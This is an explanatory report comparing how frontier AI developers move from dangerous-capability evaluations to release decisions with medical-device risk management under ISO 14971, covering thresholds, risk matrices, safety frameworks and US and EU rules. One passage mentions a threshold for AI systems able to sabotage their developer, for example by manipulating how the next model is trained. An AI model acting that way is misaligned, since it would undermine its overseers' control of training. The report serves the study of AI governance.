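# From dangerous-capability evaluations to release decisions, with lessons from medical devices

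## The two release decisions and the steps they share

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI releases one, its staff test whether the model could cause severe harm or help someone else cause it, and its leaders then decide what to do with the model. Makers of medical devices have long faced a similar decision. An infusion pump or a pacemaker can kill a patient as well as treat one, so the maker writes down beforehand how much risk it will accept, adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, weighs that risk against the benefit to patients, and keeps a record that outsiders can check. Frontier developers run tests and do some of the other steps. What must they add to a test score before they can use it to decide on a release?

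### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. The subjects that recur in developers' published safety frameworks are weapons of mass destruction (especially biological ones), hacking, and the automation of AI research.

For biology, an evaluator might recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only a web search, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless procedure that resembles one step in making a pathogen. The gap between the groups is the model's uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. For hacking, the evaluator can put the model on an isolated network, plant a flaw in one machine, and see whether the model finds it and uses it to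 read a protected file. For automated AI research, the evaluator might give the model a fixed amount of computing time to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, then compare the result with what experienced engineers achieved with the same amount of computing time.

Each of these tests produces a score, which is not enough to determine risk. Nobody can tell from a hacking score of 70% how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta had published by 2025 with international standards on risk. It found that the companies relied heavily on tests of the model and tended to leave unclear how a result translates into a level of risk. The companies have since revised their frameworks, so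 the finding describes the earlier versions more than the current ones.

### Go, no-go and the options between them

"Go" means the developer makes the model available to customers or the public, with whatever safeguards it has added. "No-go" means the developer withholds the model or, in the extreme case, stops developing it. Many of the practical options fall between the two.

With restricted access, the developer lets only selected users use the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. With a delay, the developer holds the model back for further testing or stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum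 and colleagues, 2026) also lists gradual release and hosted access. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) on its own servers, so it can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model later. A developer that posts the weights for download loses that control because it cannot recall the copies.

The remaining option is internal use only. It keeps the model away from outside criminals but does little to reduce the risk from automated AI research, because a model could speed up AI development most at the company that built it. Outsiders also know least about this option. Ziosi and colleagues report in *Open Problems* that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that some researchers suspect companies largely lack formal procedures for deciding to do so.

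### The device vocabulary and the ISO 14971 steps

Device makers take their terms from *Medical devices* (2019), the third edition of a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that the industry calls ISO 14971. The standard is voluntary, but regulators in the US and the EU recognize it, and most makers follow it. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has put its risk controls in place. AI developers call these controls safeguards or mitigations.

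An infusion pump is a machine that pushes fluid, such as morphine, into a patient at a controlled rate. One hazard is uncontrolled flow, in which the drug runs in when it should not. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists several possible causes, including a broken valve and a pump placed much higher than the point where the line enters the body. The hazardous situation begins only when a patient is connected to the pump. With morphine, the harm is slowed breathing and, at worst, death. To state the risk, the maker has to say how often this chain of events would lead to harm and how severe the harm would be.

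The maker can then add an alarm and a mechanism that stops free flow, but some risk remains. The alarm's speaker can fail, and the FDA also lists users who miss an alarm in a noisy room or ignore it because the pump has sounded so many needless ones. In the last case the safeguard itself creates a risk, and device makers have to look for such risks as a separate task.

The device method also covers deliberate misuse. ISO defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use that the maker did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, whether accidental or deliberate. The FDA's example for pumps is a patient at home who tampers with the settings to change the dose.

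In outline, the maker takes these steps:

1. Top management sets a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable, and the maker writes a plan that contains the acceptance criteria for the device.
2. The maker states the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards and hazardous situations, and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
3. It compares each estimated risk with the criteria.
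4. Where a risk is too high, it chooses and fits safeguards, judges the residual risk, weighs that risk against the benefits if it still fails the criteria, and checks whether the safeguards have introduced new risks.
5. It judges all the remaining risks together, as the overall residual risk.
6. Before sale, it reviews whether it has carried out the plan and records the result in a report.
7. During production and after sale, it collects information about the device and acts on whatever proves relevant to safety.

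ISO prescribes the steps and not the level of risk. Makers must have objective criteria, but they choose the criteria themselves.

### The frontier sequence

AI developers follow a shorter sequence. It starts with a threat model, which describes who might use the model to cause harm, how, and to whom. *Open Problems* (Ziosi and colleagues) gives a simplified example in which criminal groups with moderate resources attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. The groups use AI to harvest email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages that trick employees into opening it. Because each step now takes less skill and time, the groups attack more often and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money.

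The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, described in advance, at which it commits to adding stronger safeguards or stopping. Evaluators then test the model. If the results reach or come close to the threshold, engineers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and protecting the weights from theft. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model. The two sequences correspond roughly as follows.

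| Device maker | Frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Intended use, foreseeable misuse, hazards and hazardous situations | Threat model |
| Acceptance criteria | Capability threshold |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Risk controls and residual risk | Safeguards |
| Overall residual risk, benefits and final review | Release decision |

The two processes are least alike in the middle of the table. A device maker sets acceptance criteria for harm and estimates its probability and severity. An AI developer sets a threshold for what the model can do, and its evaluation produces a score. This difference is easy to miss because the two fields use the word "evaluation" differently. In the ISO vocabulary, risk evaluation means comparing an estimated risk with the criteria to determine whether it is acceptable. AI companies use "evaluation" for the test itself,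 which belongs to the earlier step of risk analysis, as Ziosi and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 comparison. An AI developer can therefore truthfully announce that it has completed its evaluations without having judged whether any risk is acceptable.

If a bench test shows that a pump runs 5% fast, the maker can use that result to help decide whether to release it. The maker has already worked out, for the intended drugs and patients, what size of dosing error injures people, how often such an error would occur and how much of that risk it will accept. AI developers have usually worked out little of this for a model's hacking score, partly because they have less evidence of past harm to work from. The FDA could draw on reports of injuries and recalls when it described what goes wrong with pumps. Records of rare and very severe AI harms are sparse or nonexistent, so developers have to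 rely more on expert judgment.

The shortcut still has some merit, because ability is what evaluators can measure before release, and a low score can make further estimates unnecessary. If a model plainly cannot find even simple flaws in software, and the testers drew out the best it could do, nobody needs to estimate how many criminals would use it to find them. If the model scores high, the developer has to consider attackers, safeguards and consequences along with the score when arguing for release.

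Frontier developers also tend to skip the step in which a device maker judges all the remaining risks together. They mostly accept or reject risks one subject at a time, and *Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues, found that the criteria for an overall judgment are often absent or implicit. It is unclear how to add a risk of cyberattack to a risk of biological attack, or whether a single unacceptable risk should prevent the model's release.

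### Who decides

A device's maker first judges whether the residual risks are acceptable and whether the product is fit to sell. In the US, most infusion pumps then go through a route called 510(k), in which the FDA determines whether the new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker cannot sell the pump until the FDA clears it. In the EU, a notified body, an independent organization that a member state designates for this work, assesses all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. Once a pump is on the market, someone must still decide whether to use it on a particular patient. The ISO standard does not cover that decision, and in some cases only a qualified practitioner who knows the patient can make it. A general-purpose model often reaches its users without anyone comparable deciding whether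 it is suitable for them.

A company's leaders decide whether to release a frontier model, though the arrangements differ. In the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues examined, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether certain measures were sufficient, and also shared plans with the board. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee had an oversight role.

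So far, legislators have mostly regulated what companies must document and publish. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs explains in a report on the model why it is going ahead. The Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that doesn't comply, but developers don't need the Commission's approval to release one. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose whether they used outside evaluators, though CSIS notes that using them is optional.

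New York came closer to regulating the decision itself. Its RAISE Act originally barred large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended version drops this bar and does not require a yearly outside audit, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It mainly requires disclosure. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer must publish a report before or at deployment that covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

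Illinois, by contrast, will be the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, under a law its governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement does not take effect until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law, but unlike in an FDA review, no release will depend on the result.

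The US federal government relies on agreements with developers. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release, and five developers have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that does the testing. Outsiders have had trouble judging how this works because the White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Also in September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, according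 to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

It is unclear how voluntary all this is in practice. On June 12, 2026 the government used an export control directive to block people who are not US citizens from Mythos and from Fable, another Anthropic model, so it can already decide who gets a model even without a licensing law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, writing that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release of an advanced model would "in effect" formalize what the administration already does. That bill is one of three federal proposals that would explicitly let the government block a dangerous model. None of them had become law by early December 2026.

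## How device makers define acceptable risk in advance

A device maker decides what risk it will accept before its engineers estimate the risks of a particular product. If managers already knew that a pump was likely to kill one patient in 200,000, they would be tempted to call that rate acceptable. ISO gives this reason for the order in ISO/TR 24971, the guidance that accompanies ISO 14971, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints in *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023).

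The maker starts with a company-wide policy on acceptable risk and uses it to set criteria for each product.

### The policy and the plan

Clause 4.2 of ISO 14971 makes top management responsible for the policy on acceptable risk, because only the people who run the company can assign authority, set priorities and provide staff and money. The policy tells staff how to set limits for each product, but does not need to contain the limits themselves. It has to draw on regulations, international standards, the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the known concerns of stakeholders such as patients and clinicians. Bills (2020), who has served for more than 20 years on the working group that writes the standard, explains in *ISO TR 24971:2020* that "state of the art" refers to what practitioners commonly do, which may be well short of the newest technology.

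The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, gives the example of a very strict policy under which no device may carry a risk of death or other catastrophic harm. It adds that a company with this policy might be unable to sell some devices, such as morphine pumps.

The criteria for the product itself go into its risk management plan, under clause 4.4. The ISO guidance gives examples of criteria from each source. A maker might take from regulation the rule that the device must stay safe when any single part fails. It might use standards and the state of the art to set a limit on the electric current that leaks from the device, or to require that the device survive a drop at least as well as a similar product on the market. If the public is worried about materials from cattle, the maker might require designers to essentially eliminate the risks from those materials.

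Several of the criteria for acceptable risk don't include a probability. For example, if a device's measured leakage current is below the limit in the relevant standard, the maker may presume that the risk is acceptable unless accident reports or other evidence suggest otherwise. The experts who wrote the standard have already judged that risk, and their draft has gone through international comment and voting. Makers need limits on probability mainly for hazards that no standard covers. They also need criteria for harms whose probability nobody can estimate, such as those from software failure or sabotage, and they can base those criteria on severity alone.

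Many companies skipped most of this. They drew a chart of severity against probability, marked a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and treated the chart as their policy. Bills calls this an incorrect reading of the standard. Van Vroonhoven, who heads the same working group, likewise stresses in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that a risk chart "by itself is not the criteria", since the criteria must also account for regulations and standards. Bills adds that some companies use a single chart for all their devices, although the acceptable level should clearly differ between classes of device.

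### A standard without a level

ISO leaves the level of acceptable risk to device makers because patients, clinicians, makers and governments can each weigh the same risk differently against the expected benefit. The rule is still in force, as ISO confirmed the 2019 edition of the standard in March 2025, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO 14971:2019*. A June 2026 supplement for devices that use machine learning does not expand the requirements, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026).

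Companies have used this freedom to set very different limits. An auditor's essay, MEDTEQ's *ISO 14971*, reports that some companies allow less than one high-severity event in a million per year, while others allow one in 100,000 uses. If hospital staff use a device 100 times a year, the looser limit permits one event a year for every 1,000 devices, about 1,000 times as many as the stricter limit.

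Even the stricter limit may be too loose, because makers apply it to one chain of events at a time while patients face all of them. The auditor imagines 350 million Americans with 20 electrical devices each, and ten ways for each device to cause severe harm. If each of these risks were one in a million per year, the devices would kill 70,000 Americans annually. The auditor suggests one in 100 million as a more sensible target for deaths that the equipment alone causes.

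### A worked example: an infusion pump

A maker that needs to combine probability and severity usually draws a risk matrix. The ISO guidance includes five sample severity classes: negligible (inconvenience or temporary discomfort), minor (temporary injury), serious (injury that needs medical or surgical treatment), critical (permanent impairment or irreversible injury) and catastrophic (death). Its five sample probability classes run from "improbable" (below one in a million) to "frequent" (one in 1,000 or more).

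Suppose the maker of a hospital infusion pump adopts these classes and counts harm per infusion. It then has to assign each combination of classes to a region. The three regions below follow the guidance, but the boundaries between them are invented for illustration.

| Chance of harm per infusion | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 1,000 or more | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
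| Probable: 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | Insignificant | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Occasional: 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | Insignificant | Investigate | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Remote: 1 in a million up to 1 in 100,000 | Insignificant | Insignificant | Investigate | Investigate | Unacceptable |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Insignificant | Insignificant | Insignificant | Investigate | Investigate |

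"Investigate" means the maker must look for further safeguards. If it finds none it can implement, the risk may still be acceptable under its criteria.

One of the three hazards the engineers now classify is a sharp edge on the casing, which they expect to cut a nurse's finger in four of every million infusions. They rate a small cut as a minor injury and four in a million as "remote", so the risk is insignificant and acceptable.

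Another hazard is mains electricity inside the pump, for which the guidance gives the probabilities. For a user to be exposed to a live wire, its insulation must crack (one chance in 100) and fall off (one in 10), and the user must turn the device on (one in 10) and then remove the cover (one in 10). Multiplied together, these give one chance in 100,000. An exposed user has a one in 1,000 chance of touching the wire and dying, so the overall chance of death is one in 100 million. Death counts as catastrophic and this probability as "improbable", a combination that the maker has to investigate. The wire can also burn the user, with an overall chance of one in 10 million. A burn that needs treatment counts as serious, and at this probability it falls in the insignificant region. The maker has to consider both outcomes, because looking only at the worst one can hide a milder harm that happens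 far more often.

The remaining hazard is uncontrolled flow of morphine. Suppose the engineers estimate that it would kill two patients in every 100,000 infusions. The frequency is "occasional" and the harm is catastrophic, so the risk is unacceptable and the pump can't go on sale as it stands. The engineers add a clamp that shuts the tube whenever someone takes it out of the pump, and their estimate falls to five deaths in 10 million infusions. The risk moves to "investigate", and they look for a better safeguard or one to add to the clamp.

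Only the risk from the sharp edge is acceptable outright. If the morphine risk had stayed unacceptable and no workable safeguard remained, the maker could have tried to show that the benefits outweighed it, changed the design, or narrowed the intended use to exclude vulnerable patients. If none of these options worked, van Vroonhoven writes, the maker would have to abandon development.

### How a matrix can put risks in the wrong order

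After the engineers fit the clamp, the two fatal risks sit in the same cell of the matrix, although the morphine death is 50 times as likely as the electric shock. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox called this range compression, one of the faults he described in his influential critique *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%.

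Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. In the pump matrix, one death per million infusions is unacceptable, while nine permanent injuries per million fall under "investigate". If the company considers a death five times as bad as a permanent injury, the injury risk is nine units and the death risk is five, so the larger risk gets the milder rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a similar case from Cox, involving fuel leaks and a matrix from a US military standard.

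Cox showed that risk matrices perform worse when the more severe harms are the rarer ones. Suppose a four-cell matrix rates probability and severity from 0 to 1, with each scale split at 0.5, and the size of a risk is the product of the two. A hazard is "low" if both numbers are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. In a group of hazards whose two numbers always add up to 0.75, every "medium" hazard is smaller than every "low" one. For example, a hazard with 0.375 on both scales is rated "low" and has a size of about 0.14, while one with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated "medium" but has a size of only 0.065. A company that fixed the "medium" hazards first would do worse than one that picked at random. It is common in medicine for the more severe harms to be rarer, because minor injuries usually outnumber deaths.

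Careful design removes some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) describes the conditions Cox worked out under which a matrix's ranking agrees with a numerical one. The most basic is that every risk in the top region must be larger than every risk in the bottom region. Cells from these two regions therefore can't share an edge, because two nearly identical risks on either side of it would get opposite ratings. The pump matrix keeps its "unacceptable" and "insignificant" cells apart, but it still reverses the order of the death and the injury, because one is in the top region and the other is in the middle region, and this condition doesn't compare those two regions.

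Practitioners have replied that matrices serve other purposes. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, says a matrix gets people in a workshop to discuss risks, keeps them on track and gives their priorities some consistency, and that the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a later article, he mostly agrees with the critics' findings but argues that they test a poorly defined matrix in isolation from the information people put into it, so their results don't reflect real use.

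This reply's point about definitions partly applies to devices. Under the ISO guidance, makers should define explicit classes with numerical ranges that do not overlap, and justify the matrix they choose. This reduces disagreement over which cell a hazard belongs in, but it doesn't prevent the reversals above, which occurred in a matrix with exact numerical classes.

Device makers use risk matrices to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so the defence of matrices as an aid to discussion helps them less. Wilkinson and David (2009) argue in *Back to Basics* that matrices are suitable for comparing risks within one system or activity, but not for deciding whether a single risk is tolerable. *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which reports two randomized online experiments with 2,699 participants, found that matrices did not always convey risk better than plain text.

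### When to stop reducing a risk

ISO lets the policy state how far the company will go in reducing risks, and makers have mostly argued over two principles. One is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, under which a maker keeps adding safeguards until the next one is no longer reasonable to add. A safeguard is technically impracticable if it would spoil the device, as when a surgeon's electric cutting tool gets so little power that it no longer cuts. It is economically impracticable if it would make the device too expensive for patients to get. The ISO guidance says that a maker should not use economics to justify an unnecessary risk.

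The other principle, that makers must reduce risks "as far as possible", is law in the EU under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. The regulation defines this as reducing risks as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio, and the definition does not include cost. The maker has to keep adding safeguards until another one would do more harm than good, for example because a pump already has so many alarms that nurses would start ignoring them.

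The risk from the pump's sharp edge is in the "insignificant" region, so under an ALARP policy that exempts such risks, the maker could leave the edge alone. Under the EU rule, the maker must still round off the edge if doing so would prevent the cuts without making the pump less useful. The training company Medical Device HQ's *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability according to ISO 14971:2019* also says that bringing a risk below a threshold is not sufficient under the regulation.

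A risk matrix can show an EU device maker that a risk is still too high, but it cannot show that the maker may stop reducing it. The matrix records only how likely and how severe a harm is. Whether the maker may stop depends on which other safeguards exist and how each would affect the device's benefits. The regulation also requires the maker to weigh all known and foreseeable risks against the benefits, including those the matrix classes as insignificant.

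The dispute over this began under the EU's older device laws, which also said "as far as possible" but did not define it. In 2010 the European Commission objected to the way ISO 14971 covered those laws. The 2012 European edition then told makers not to weigh economic considerations when applying ALARP, and not to apply any criteria of acceptability until they had met the basic legal requirements on reducing risks and weighing them against benefits. Assessors and industry associations replied in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They warned that reducing risk without limit could make devices unaffordable, and cited a passage in the law allowing for "technical and economical considerations". They also proposed that a maker could stop when, for example, the device complied with a recognized safety standard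 or the maker found that further measures would not improve safety. The Commission did not accept the paper.

The European standards body withdrew the 2012 edition when the 2019 edition appeared, but proving that a risk is as low as possible remains hard. Bills considers it difficult, if not impossible, to give auditors objective evidence of this, because a maker could always add another safeguard with a tiny effect. BSI assesses devices for the EU market. Its set of answers, *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), advises makers to add safeguards until the risk stops falling or the benefit-risk ratio starts to worsen. It also accepts that a maker may need no further safeguards if the risk is already as low as possible by the maker's criteria.

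In practice, makers combine the approaches. Medical Device HQ's sample policy requires staff to reduce each risk as far as possible and also to bring it within the limits of a matrix, which are based on the state of the art. Van Vroonhoven similarly suggests using international standards to decide when to stop reducing a risk, where those standards contain specific technical solutions. "As far as possible" then often means as far as current standards and good practice go, which is easier for an assessor to check. The legal wording may still change, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the regulation to make the device rules simpler and less burdensome.

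### Criteria for all the risks together

A pump can meet the criteria for each individual risk and still be too dangerous, because many small risks can add up to a large one. ISO therefore requires the plan to include a method for evaluating the overall residual risk and criteria for accepting it. These criteria can differ from those for individual risks.

The maker can't add up the individual risks, because the harms differ in kind and severity, and some of the probabilities come from good data while others are guesses. Safeguards can also conflict. The ISO guidance describes an X-ray table with two instructions for staff: never leave an unconscious patient unattended, and stand behind the protective screen while taking the image. A nurse who is alone with an unconscious patient may be unable to follow both.

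The guidance lists several ways to judge the overall residual risk, without recommending one over the others. The maker can plot all the residual risks on one matrix and look for clusters near the boundary of the unacceptable region. It can also compare the device with similar ones on the market, or ask experts who had no part in designing it. Under the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, makers first compared the overall risk with their criteria and considered the benefits only if the risk didn't meet them. Van Vroonhoven explains that this left makers unsure which criteria to use in the first comparison. Since 2019, they have made a single judgment that always takes the benefits into account, using a method they must state in the risk management plan.

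### Changing the criteria after the results arrive

ISO lets makers change their criteria for acceptable risk during development and after sale. BSI notes that makers must update them when the state of the art changes, for instance when a safer alternative becomes available. A rule against all changes would leave companies judging new devices by old practice.

The maker must record every change to the plan in the risk management file, the set of documents it keeps throughout the device's life. With ordinary version control, each version of the plan carries a date and the name of the person who approved it. An assessor can then compare dates to see whether the maker loosened a limit after a test showed that the device exceeded it. People with the proper authority must also sign the report of the final review before sale.

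The Johner Institute reports that notified bodies in the EU often check the acceptance matrix first and with particular care. They may focus more on its content than on when the maker set it. The notified bodies' 2014 paper listed six questions for assessors, including whether the maker had reduced all risks to an acceptable level and weighed the overall risk against the benefits. None of the questions concerned when the maker had set its criteria.

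A maker can also change the result by revising its risk estimate and leaving its criteria alone. In the pump matrix, a fatal risk of 1.1 in a million is unacceptable, while one of 0.9 in a million only calls for investigation. Lowering the estimate by about a fifth is therefore enough to change the result, and where the estimate rests on expert judgment, an assessor has little to check it against. The MEDTEQ auditor finds, however, that estimates are often too high, at 10, 100 or even 1,000 times the rates that occur in practice. The auditor also says that loose criteria survive inspection because nobody has reliable measurements of risk to test them against, whereas engineers can test a new circuit by feeding signals into it and checking the output.

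The evidence on how well these criteria work consists largely of impressions from auditors and consultants. These impressions suggest that the numerical limits contribute less to safety than their place in the plan implies. For shocks, burns, fires and mechanical injuries from electrical devices, one auditor estimates that each hazardous situation causes well under one death per 100 million devices per year, far fewer than many companies' criteria allow. The auditor credits makers, regulators, test agencies and the writers of standards, along with the wide safety margins that good engineers build in by habit, such as using a part that can handle several times the expected load. The criteria matter more when cost or competition pushes a maker to accept a risk it could still reduce, because a loose limit then lets the company record that risk as acceptable.

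## What frontier developers have committed to in advance

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a safety framework that describes how capable a model may become before the company strengthens its safeguards or stops. These frameworks are the closest thing AI developers have to the acceptance criteria in a device maker's plan.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as help a science graduate make a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

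Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a company that sets one has to decide directly how much risk is too much. A capability is only an indirect guide to harm. For instance, a model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to find and repair the same flaws. But nobody can yet estimate a model's risk reliably, whereas testers can at least check its capabilities. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company set a risk threshold first, use it to choose a capability threshold, and then base most of its decisions on the capability threshold.

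Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most one chance in 1,000 per year of a biological attack that kills thousands of people (all numbers here are invented). If its experts expect ten groups a year to attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about one in 10,000. The company then sets its capability threshold at the lowest level of model ability that would have this effect. Testers have to check only whether the model reaches that level, but anyone who thinks the threshold is wrong can dispute the number of groups or the limit on added risk.

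The published frameworks contain little of this reasoning. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is a partial exception. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but sets no numerical limit on the acceptable probability of such harm.

### The thresholds in the three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how the company trains the next model.

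The table compares the thresholds for weapons and for AI research with those of the other two companies. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of its framework has since added "tracked" levels to them.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
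| Weapons, higher level | Replaces scarce world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a threat without human help | None |
| AI research, lower level | None | "High": is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate |
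| AI research, higher level | Could replace all the company's research staff at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | "Critical": works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for hacking. Anthropic has none, although hacking ability was the reason it restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. A company's thresholds cover only the dangers it chose to include, and one of its hardest release decisions may be about a danger they leave out.

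Some of the descriptions are quite specific. For novel weapons, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, a model that would replace the few hundred people in the world with the relevant expertise, and harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It does not specify a test result that would settle whether a model has reached this level, and writes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide this. In OpenAI's version 2, automated tests prompted closer study, and a group of senior staff then weighed all the evidence. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches the critical level.

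In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic specified its evaluations in advance. It stopped doing so in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Device makers also change their bench tests, but the limit on leakage current stays at the same number of microamperes. When a limit is described in words instead, the choice of test partly determines what the limit means.

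Automated research is the hardest ability to define. Under Anthropic's definition, the speed of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. For example, if more computing power and better methods previously made models nine times as strong each year, by some measure, doubled speed would make them 81 times as strong (nine times nine). The definition also requires the company to find it plausible that much of the doubling comes from AI doing research rather than from extra staff or computers.

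Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant the speed of progress, not the productivity of researchers, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the output. In July it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI compensates for the loss of other sources of progress and the overall pace stays level, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

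Anthropic has already had to apply the definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models were already past the threshold.

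The companies also differ in what they do once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's version 2 generally required safeguards before release for models at "High". For models at "Critical", it also required safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. Google DeepMind's version 3 required a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An internal governance body had to approve the safety case before general release. Anthropic used to have a comparable rule.

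### How Anthropic's promise to pause became a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied a promise to pause if those safeguards were not ready.

The policy tied each capability threshold to a set of measures called an AI Safety Level. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons needed level 3, or ASL-3, which required protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If full testing did not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it.

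Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendation. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet the recommendation continuously. The two differ most for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody could use the model to cause a catastrophe, including users backed by the most capable states and the developer's own chief executive. The developer would probably need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organization. Anthropic itself plans to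 run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. It does not promise to reach the recommended level of security, or to wait until it has.

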